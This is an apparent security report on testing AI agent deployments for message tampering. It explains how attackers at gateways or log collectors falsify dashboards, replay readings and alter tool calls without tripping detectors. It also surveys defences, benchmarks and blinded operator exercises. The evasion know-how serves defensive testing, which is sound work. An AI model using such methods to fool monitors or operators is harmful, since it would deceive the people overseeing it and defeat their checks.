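| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 80, 100, 100 | 93.3 | −13.3, 6.7, 6.7 | 16.3 | Alarm |
| 80, 80, 100 | 86.7 | −6.7, −6.7, 13.3 | 16.3 | Alarm |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 94, 100, 100 | 98 | −4, 2, 2 | 4.9 | Pass |

An attacker who made 20 of the 100 requests with a stolen key could hide them by lowering all three counters to 80 (c = −20 in the notation above), but lowering only one counter sets off the alarm.

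Lowering two readings also sets off the alarm, but the unaltered reading now has the largest difference, so software that discarded the most suspicious reading would discard that one and accept 80. Power engineers already knew that related errors could cause this mistake, and had developed better methods for finding the bad meters. But Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that these methods still used the residual to decide whether there were any bad readings to find.

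The last row shows that an attacker can also hide a small change within the margin allowed for ordinary errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter studied this as a separate attack and found that it could increase the damage.

### How many readings an attacker needs

An attacker often needs to change only a few readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that when a system estimates n quantities from m readings, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the readings can always falsify the estimates undetected. Far fewer may be enough. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to change only 10 to give one quantity a chosen false value, because most meters in a large grid are unaffected by any one quantity.

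The proof also shows that the attacker can always find an undetected attack if there are fewer than n readings she can't change. With one quantity and three counters, the company must therefore protect at least one counter. If the attacker can't change the provider's count, she can't lower the other two to 80 without setting off the alarm.

An AI dashboard might have a dozen panels, but if they all use data from one log collector, whoever controls the collector can change them all at once. Adding more panels that use the same collector wouldn't help the operator detect this, but a count obtained directly from the provider would.

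An attacker on a power grid has to know its current layout, which changes with maintenance and is normally available only in control centres, and has to reach meters that may be behind locked doors. On an AI dashboard, the relationships between readings are often obvious (every completed request should have a reply), and one compromised collector may give access to all the readings. But software can count requests exactly, so a company can often set a tighter threshold for mismatches than a power company could. Retries, stored answers and unsynchronised clocks will still cause some mismatches without any tampering.

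Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their attack only in simulations with the simplified model, which becomes less accurate for large grids. They also say that experienced operators might notice something odd that the software missed. Their proof doesn't cover text such as "212 tests passed", but the same weakness applies if the test result, the agent's summary and the dashboard all depend on one altered message.

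### Random probes against replayed readings

An attacker who replays old readings doesn't have to calculate anything, because the readings were genuine and already agreed with each other. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) analyses an attacker who records a machine's sensors during steady operation, then replays the recording while disrupting the machine. The paper compares this with intruders who replay security camera footage. Stuxnet used the same method in its attack on gas pressure.

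Mo and Sinopoli's defence is to add a small random signal to the commands that the controller sends. If the ordinary command at time t is u(t), the controller sends

u(t) + d(t)

where d(t) is random and only the controller knows it in advance. A pump might run slightly faster for one second and slightly slower for the next. Genuine readings will show the effects of these changes, but a recording will show the effects of the random signal from when the attacker made it. The controller compares the readings with what it has just sent, and the mismatch exposes the replay.

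In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar use a similar random signal to detect sensors that invent readings. They show that a malicious sensor that doesn't know the signal can't distort its readings significantly without being detected. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain that a defender may need to intervene in this way because a detector that only observes can fail against an attacker who knows how the system works and controls enough of its inputs and outputs.

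The random signal makes the machine run slightly less well. A stronger signal is easier to detect but disturbs the machine more. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, choose the signal by balancing ease of detection against disturbance to the machine.

An operator can probe an AI dashboard in a similar way. She could have the coding agent run a harmless command that prints a random six-digit number, then check whether the number appears on the dashboard. If an attacker were replaying an hour of old activity, the new number would almost certainly be missing. The test would also reveal a dashboard that had stopped updating.

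Such a visible probe is easier to defeat than one on a machine. An attacker at the log collector can read the number and insert it into the old recording. The operator could make this harder by varying ordinary work instead, for example by sending 17 normal requests in one minute and four in the next, then checking whether the request counter shows the same change. An attacker who couldn't tell these requests from other work would have to report all the activity accurately or risk omitting part of the probe.

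Even a well-hidden probe can miss a single altered entry. An attacker may let every new event through and change only the entry that shows version 4.1. The dashboard would then respond to the probe correctly while still showing the wrong version. Probes help detect replayed and frozen readings, but the operator needs a signature or an independent check to detect this kind of change.

### Judging a reply by its content

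Developers who use a gateway often have only the reply to examine. In their study of gateways, Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without the provider's help. Crosley gives the detailed results. They all come from artificial samples that the researchers generated, so the rates in real use could be quite different.

The first defence was a policy gate, which blocks a command if it downloads from a domain or installs a package that isn't on an approved list. It blocked all 1,000 malicious samples, half of which substituted one package for another. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from legitimate mirror sites that weren't on the list.

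An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time in a simple follow-up test. She could host her program on an approved domain, or place a script on the machine first and then have an innocent-looking command run it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the gate only as a coarse filter. Crosley points out that one part of their paper describes a gate with no list of packages. That version would miss a misspelled package name, because the package would still come from an approved site.

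The allowlist in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* worked in much the same way but blocked fewer than half of the malicious calls. The choice of samples probably explains most of the gap. The policy gate's samples all involved a download or an installation, whereas the allowlist's samples also included bugs and data theft that might involve neither.

The second defence, anomaly screening, scores each tool call on features such as risky shell commands and unusually random text. Liu and colleagues tested it at two settings. "Conditional" attacks are ones the gateway carries out only when a trigger occurs.

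| Harmless calls flagged | Ordinary altered commands flagged | Substituted packages flagged | Conditional attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 1% | 43.5% | Almost none | Not reported by Crosley |

Even the first setting could be hard to use. If a gateway altered one tool call in every 1,000, the screening would flag about 67 harmless calls for each altered call, which it might still miss. A developer would soon have good reason to stop investigating every alarm. Liu and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which calls to review first.

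The third defence is a log that the developer's software can add to but not rewrite. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes and stores the request and response, the gateway's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of the response. After an incident, the company can use the log to find out which sessions used a particular gateway and which passwords they exposed. The log doesn't block anything, and if a gateway alters a response, the log contains the altered version rather than the original.

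Xie and colleagues conclude from these results that an attacker can evade all three defences, and cite this as a reason to secure the gateway itself. Their conclusion is fair for an attacker who knows the defences. The policy gate is still worth having against one who doesn't, since it stopped every obvious attack in the test with little downside.

### Statistical tests of replies

A company can also test many replies together with Model Equality Testing, which checks whether a set of replies from a gateway and a set from the official model could come from the same distribution. Luo and colleagues applied it at a significance level of 0.05, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of honest cases.

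The test flagged 90.0% of runs in which the gateway had altered the request, but only 54.2% of those in which it had altered the reply. In the altered replies, the gateway had changed a tool call and then asked the same model to rewrite the surrounding prose. The developer therefore received prose that the model itself had written, and the test doesn't examine the tool call separately.

The test flagged 54.2% of the altered runs, whereas a test that couldn't distinguish them from honest runs would flag about 5%. This contradicts Luo and colleagues' claim that such a reply is "statistically indistinguishable from an honest one". However, the test misses almost half of the altered runs. It also can't show that a flagged gateway has changed a tool call, because a cheaper model or extra instructions could produce a similar difference.

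Response times are not much better evidence. Rewriting the prose adds delay, but 74% of that delay fell within the normal variation of honest gateways. Detectors that search for malicious content caught only 30% of the altered replies on coding tasks.

Luo and colleagues also tested prompt-injection defences with Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated agent tasks. One reduced the success rate of altered replies from 74.6% to 45.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell to 48.3%, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence.

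Statistical tests are weakest against a gateway that rarely interferes. If it alters one reply in every 1,000, a random sample of 250 replies will contain no altered ones 78% of the time. Liu and colleagues found two gateways with hidden triggers on the market. These were even harder to test because each altered nothing until its trigger occurred.

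## How to test a deployment for message tampering

The owner of a deployment can put a simulated attacker on each link between components, alter messages on purpose and record what the receivers do. The owner does not have to wait for a component to misbehave, as a customer testing somebody else's gateway does. The test measures the deployment's defences, so it is useful even if no supplier is hostile.

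### An isolated copy with a separate record

The owner needs written permission from whoever runs each component, including any outside gateway or model provider, because intercepting traffic on another company's system may break a contract or the law. She then builds a copy of the payment service and its agents with the same software versions, permission settings and certificate checks, but with invented customers, new passwords and no network route to production. *ClawTrap* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) followed similar rules for intercepting agents' web traffic, using isolated containers, a private network, and only synthetic credentials and financial data.

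The owner also needs ground truth, a record of what really happened, kept where the simulated attacker can't reach it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) keeps both the system's true state and the programs that judge each run in a trusted area, away from the tool servers under test. Those programs use the recorded tool calls and stored data, because an agent's own account can omit or misdescribe the tools it used. The owner can't count on the tool servers to keep such a record, because the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls (*ChainWatch*, 2026).

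The recorder's position matters too. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded traffic at the gateway, where neither the agents nor the attacker in that experiment could change it. In a test of links 1 and 2, the gateway does the tampering, so the owner has to record on both sides of it.

For each trial, the tester records the message the sender produced, the message the receiver got, the action that ran, what the screen showed, and what the operator believed. SIDEL, the test gateway described earlier, records the first three separately, which is enough to study an agent but not its operator.

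### The test matrix

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, write the basic rule for a receiver as

Received(m) ⟹ Sent(m)

for every message m. If a component receives a message, an authenticated sender must have sent exactly that message. A changed or forged message breaks this rule. A replayed one doesn't, because the sender did send it once, and neither does a message that never arrives. The owner therefore has to add that a receiver accepts each message only once, within a time limit, and notices when one is missing.

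The tester then alters one message at a time, making a harmless change that includes a random marker. For example, a changed tool call might create an empty file in a scratch folder, with the marker in the file's name. The marker makes scoring reliable, whereas ordinary keywords can also match honest work. One published record in SIDEL's set of malicious calls lists "check", "time" and "file" among the keywords for recognising the call later, and all three would also appear in honest work.

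The table gives the safe outcome for each link. Link 6 has two rows because it carries information in both directions.

| Link and receiver | Change | Drop | Delay | Replay | Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: agent software, from the gateway | Refuses the tool call and runs nothing | Reports a missing reply | Ignores a reply after the time limit | Refuses a reply from an earlier turn | Refuses a reply without the provider's signature |
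| 2: model server, from the gateway | Refuses a request that differs from the one the agent software signed | Agent software reports that it has no answer | Refuses an expired request | Refuses a request number it has already answered | Refuses a request that the agent software didn't sign |
| 3: agent software, from the tool server | Discards the test result and holds the merge | Reports "no result", never "passed" | Holds the merge until the result arrives | Refuses a result with an old request number | Refuses a server without the test runner's certificate |
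| 4: reviewing agent, from the coding agent | Refuses the requirements and asks for them again | Withholds approval | Withholds approval until they arrive | Refuses requirements from an earlier task | Refuses a sender without the coding agent's key |
| 5: log collector, from any component | Marks the entry as altered | Reports a gap in the numbering | Reports that entries are late | Flags the duplicate | Marks the entry as unverified |
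| 6: dashboard, from the log store | Shows "unverified" in place of the value | Shows the age of the last message | Shows the age of the last message | Refuses the old message and shows its age | Shows "unverified" in place of the value |
| 6: agent software, from the approval dialog | Refuses approval for a different action | Runs nothing | Runs nothing after the dialog expires | Refuses an approval it has already used | Refuses an approval without the operator's credential |

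Most companies will fail some of the tests in the first two rows if the simulated attacker is the gateway, because those tests depend on signature checks that no major provider appears to support yet. The owner should record each failure and what happened after it. If an altered tool call reaches the agent software but a rule on the production server stops the old library from starting, the company has a weakness on link 1 and a working defence behind it.

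The owner should also test the connection itself on link 3. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that one of MCP's web transports doesn't require clients to validate certificates. She can offer the agent software a plain HTTP connection, a self-signed certificate, and a valid certificate for somebody else's domain. The software should refuse all three before it sends anything.

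Some altered messages will fail for reasons unrelated to security, such as a missing file. Yang and colleagues count these as execution errors, separate from refusals. In their tests on OpenAI's platform, an attack that hid instructions in outside content succeeded in none of 15 runs, but the platform also refused none of them, so by their definitions all 15 were execution errors. A 0% success rate is therefore not enough to show that a deployment is protected, and an owner who sees one in the matrix should check that the altered message arrived.

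### Five measures

- The acceptance rate is the share of altered messages that the receiver acts on. For a dropped or delayed message, the equivalent is a trial in which the receiver carries on as if nothing were missing.
- The deception rate is the share of trials with a false view in which the operator's stated belief matches that false view.
- Time to detection runs from the first altered message until a person or an alarm reports a problem.
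- The false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the system refuses or flags.
- Lost work is the fall in honest tasks completed when the system refuses messages it can't verify, along with the staff time that the refusals take up.

A test report understates time to detection if it averages only the trials in which staff noticed the tampering. Suppose staff notice it in six of ten trials, after 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12 minutes, and never notice it in the other four. The six detections average 5.5 minutes, but the median over all ten trials is 10 minutes, counting the misses as the slowest. The report should also include the number of misses.

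A test should measure false alarms as the share of honest messages that the defence blocks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* instead reports the share of blocked calls that were harmless. With one reviewing model, this was 74 of 819, or 9.0%, but every run in that experiment contained an attack. In a deployment that nobody is attacking, every blocked call is harmless, so the share would be 100% even if the reviewer blocked only one call. The honest traffic in the test should include the reformatting that the company's gateway normally does.

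The person or program scoring a trial shouldn't have information about whether it contained an attack. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier tests of four small open-weight models and found that their scoring program had this information. When an agent used two tools as authorised, the program scored the run as normal work if the tool descriptions were clean, but as a successful attack if they were poisoned. When they rescored the trials without it, 58 apparent attacks or attempts were reclassified as authorised work, leaving three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding.

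They propose a simple check. If B is the record of what the agent did and T is the label on the trial, the scoring function f should satisfy

f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

The owner can relabel the record of an honest trial as an attack and score it again. If the score changes, the scoring is faulty because it depends on the label. Scoring that passes this check may still have other faults. In the same audit, two blinded reviewers agreed with each other on 96 requests, but their verdicts differed from the written scoring rules on four of them.

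### Blind exercises with operators

Suppose the owner runs 20 trials on link 6, each with a different operator. In each trial, a maintenance agent installs version 4.1 of the library as instructed, and the simulated attacker changes the dashboard to show 4.2. The agent behaves as it would without the attack, so scoring only the agent would show no successful attacks. If 14 of the 20 operators then say that the service is running 4.2, the deception rate is 70%.

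Operators shouldn't know which trials are false, or the exercise will measure how well they search for a known fault. Staff should agree in advance to take part during a certain month, without learning which sessions or links the exercise will affect, so that they are less on guard than the pilots in the flight simulator study. The exercise can then run as follows.

1. A controller who takes no other part in the exercise assigns sessions at random, half of them honest and half altered, and keeps the list.
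2. Each operator does ordinary work on the isolated copy, such as approving a library upgrade. Her console has no access to production, so a false reading can't lead her to change the real service.
3. At fixed points in every session, an observer who hasn't seen the list asks the same neutral questions. Which version is running? Did the tests pass? How sure are you? What would you do next?
4. The observer writes down the answers and anything the operator does to check them, such as running the tests again.
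5. Only at the end does the observer ask whether anything seemed wrong.
6. The controller compares the answers with the ground truth and tells the operator what really happened before she returns to her normal work.

The sessions without tampering show how often operators are wrong anyway. If one in 20 misreads an accurate dashboard, the 70% includes some ordinary mistakes. The owner should count "I don't know" answers separately, because an operator who gives one has not been deceived but still can't tell what the system is doing.

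The exercise needs a stopping rule that everyone knows. The controller ends a session immediately if a marked message appears outside the copy, if real customer data or a real password appears inside it, if an operator starts an emergency response that would involve outsiders, if a real incident needs the staff, or if a participant asks to stop. The owner should also set the number of sessions beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results looked good would make the measured deception rate too low.

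The results should stay anonymous, because staff who fear punishment may start to distrust every reading on days they expect an exercise. Staff may also take less care on a copy of the system than with real payments. Running the exercise in production would avoid this problem, but a deceived operator could then do real damage.

### Existing test tools

Published tools cover parts of this test. The table compares what they alter and what they score. None of them measures an operator's belief.

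| Tool | What it alters | What it scores | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, by Liu and colleagues | Model replies at the gateway | Whether an altered tool call arrives in a valid format | 100% for altered commands, 99.6% for substituted packages |
| SIDEL | Model replies at the gateway | Whether an added tool call runs | Agents stopped 0% without extra defences |
| ClawTrap, by Zhao and Cui | Web pages on their way to an agent | The agent's answer | Two demonstrations without success rates |
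| MCPSecBench, by Yang and colleagues | Tool traffic, among 17 types of attack | Successes and refusals | Interception succeeded in 15 of 15 runs on each of three platforms |
| MCP Pitfall Lab, by Hao and Tan | Tool descriptions, tool servers and images | Recorded tool calls and stored data | Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs |
| Layer measurement, by Han | Tasks that one agent sends to another | Which layer stopped the attack | Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of 900 runs |

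Liu and colleagues built a proxy called Mine for their study of malicious gateways. According to Crosley, they sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agent programs, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the four checked that a reply was intact. The figures in the table measure compatibility, so a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped an altered call after it arrived. Liu and colleagues haven't released Mine, so a company that wants to run the same test has to build its own proxy. SIDEL, whose code is public, also checks whether the call ran, but it can't test an approval dialog because it leaves out human decisions.

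ClawTrap tests tampering with the web pages that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reads. It can replace a whole page, add a pop-up, or change selected text such as a price. In one demonstration, it replaced the BBC's home page with invented news. GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as genuine, while GPT-5.4 wrote that this was not the normal page, suggested that something might be rewriting the traffic, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed.

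In the other demonstration, a false security warning appeared over Google's home page. GPT-5.4 and two other models identified it as an addition. GPT-5-nano mostly described the page's structure and didn't flag the warning. Zhao and Cui treat that as a weakness, but nothing indicates that the model obeyed the warning. Whether it failed depends on the expected outcome, which the test should have set in advance. They conclude that stronger models judge altered pages better, but two demonstrations are weak evidence for that. Neither tested subtle changes to selected text, the kind of tampering closest to a dashboard showing 4.2 instead of 4.1.

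According to *ShieldNet*, most MCP benchmarks alter tool descriptions, tool outputs or the course of a task. *MCPSecBench* is more relevant here because it also intercepts messages in transit. Interception succeeded every time on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and the coding agent Cursor, whereas Claude Desktop refused a direct prompt injection every time. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model to resist persuasion doesn't protect its messages. *MCPSecBench* attributes the interceptions to the MCP specification's lack of built-in protection. The attack was run in a controlled environment under specific conditions, so the 100% success rate doesn't apply to a deployment that enforces TLS and certificate checks. The study lists its two added defences as not applicable to interception, so it doesn't measure how well a defence designed for interception would work.

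In Han's experiment, which tested persuasion rather than tampering, an attacker sent tasks designed to make an agent install a hidden program, using 15 combinations of agent software and model. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of runs, but that rate alone would not show where the other attacks failed. The model refused from the start in 50.1% of runs and stopped partway in 13.8%. In the remaining 9.1%, the model complied but the agent software blocked the attack.

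The recorded traffic also helped explain why the attack succeeded in 12% of runs with one agent program, Hermes, but 45% with Claude Code. Hermes had added a warning that the sender was untrusted. The owner of a deployment could record whether a signature check, a policy, the model or the operator stopped each altered message. If only the model stopped a message, the owner should still count the link as unprotected, because the next model might not stop it.

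### How many trials are enough

If a receiver accepts altered messages at a true rate p, the chance that it accepts none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 trials, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
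|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can retry would have a 46% chance of getting at least one message through in 20 attempts. The 3% limit applies to each cell of the matrix separately, so 35 cells with 100 trials each require 3,500 trials, which is practical for an automated test.

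A small exercise with staff can show that a false dashboard deceives people, but it can't show that this happens rarely. If the dashboard deceives none of a company's five operators, the true deception rate could still be 45%. Even with 20 operators, a result of 14 deceived gives a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. Repeating the exercise with the same five people helps less than it seems to, because each debriefing makes them more suspicious.

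The formula also requires independent trials, and a large number of runs can contain very few. Ahmed and Abbas found that 10,200 runs in their earlier tests came from only 180 distinct requests to the four models. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a repeated request gave the same answer. Ignoring differences in model and tool description left 15 distinct tasks. If such a test had found no failures, counting all the runs would have suggested a failure rate below 0.03%. Counting the 180 requests gives an upper limit of 1.7%, and counting the 15 tasks gives 18%.

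A signature check always treats identical messages the same way, so sending one altered tool call 100 times amounts to a single trial. The owner learns more by changing a different field each time and by varying the message length, the tool type and the point in the session.

### Triggers that a test never reaches

No number of trials helps if the attack can't occur under the test's conditions. One of the malicious gateways found on the market behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Suppose such a gateway counts requests separately in each session, and the owner tests it with 1,000 sessions of 20 requests. Every session will be clean, and the formula would put the failure rate below 0.3% of sessions, even if the gateway attacked every session that went past 50 requests. If it counted by account instead, three sessions would be enough to reach the trigger, unless the owner opened a new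 account for each one.

Crosley lists other possible triggers, including the name of a tool, a keyword, the time of day and the user's settings. The owner should therefore make the test sessions resemble real work, including its longest sessions. Testing three session lengths, four programming languages, two permission settings and two times of day takes 48 combinations, or 4,800 sessions at 100 per combination. Those sessions would still miss a gateway that tampers only when a particular customer's name appears.

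Hidden triggers are a problem only when the owner is testing whether a supplier's gateway is honest. When she alters the messages herself, she knows every trial contains an attack. A signature check that rejects an altered tool call will reject it whether the gateway attacks on the first request or waits for 50. Testing the company's own receivers therefore gives more reliable evidence than looking for a dishonest gateway.
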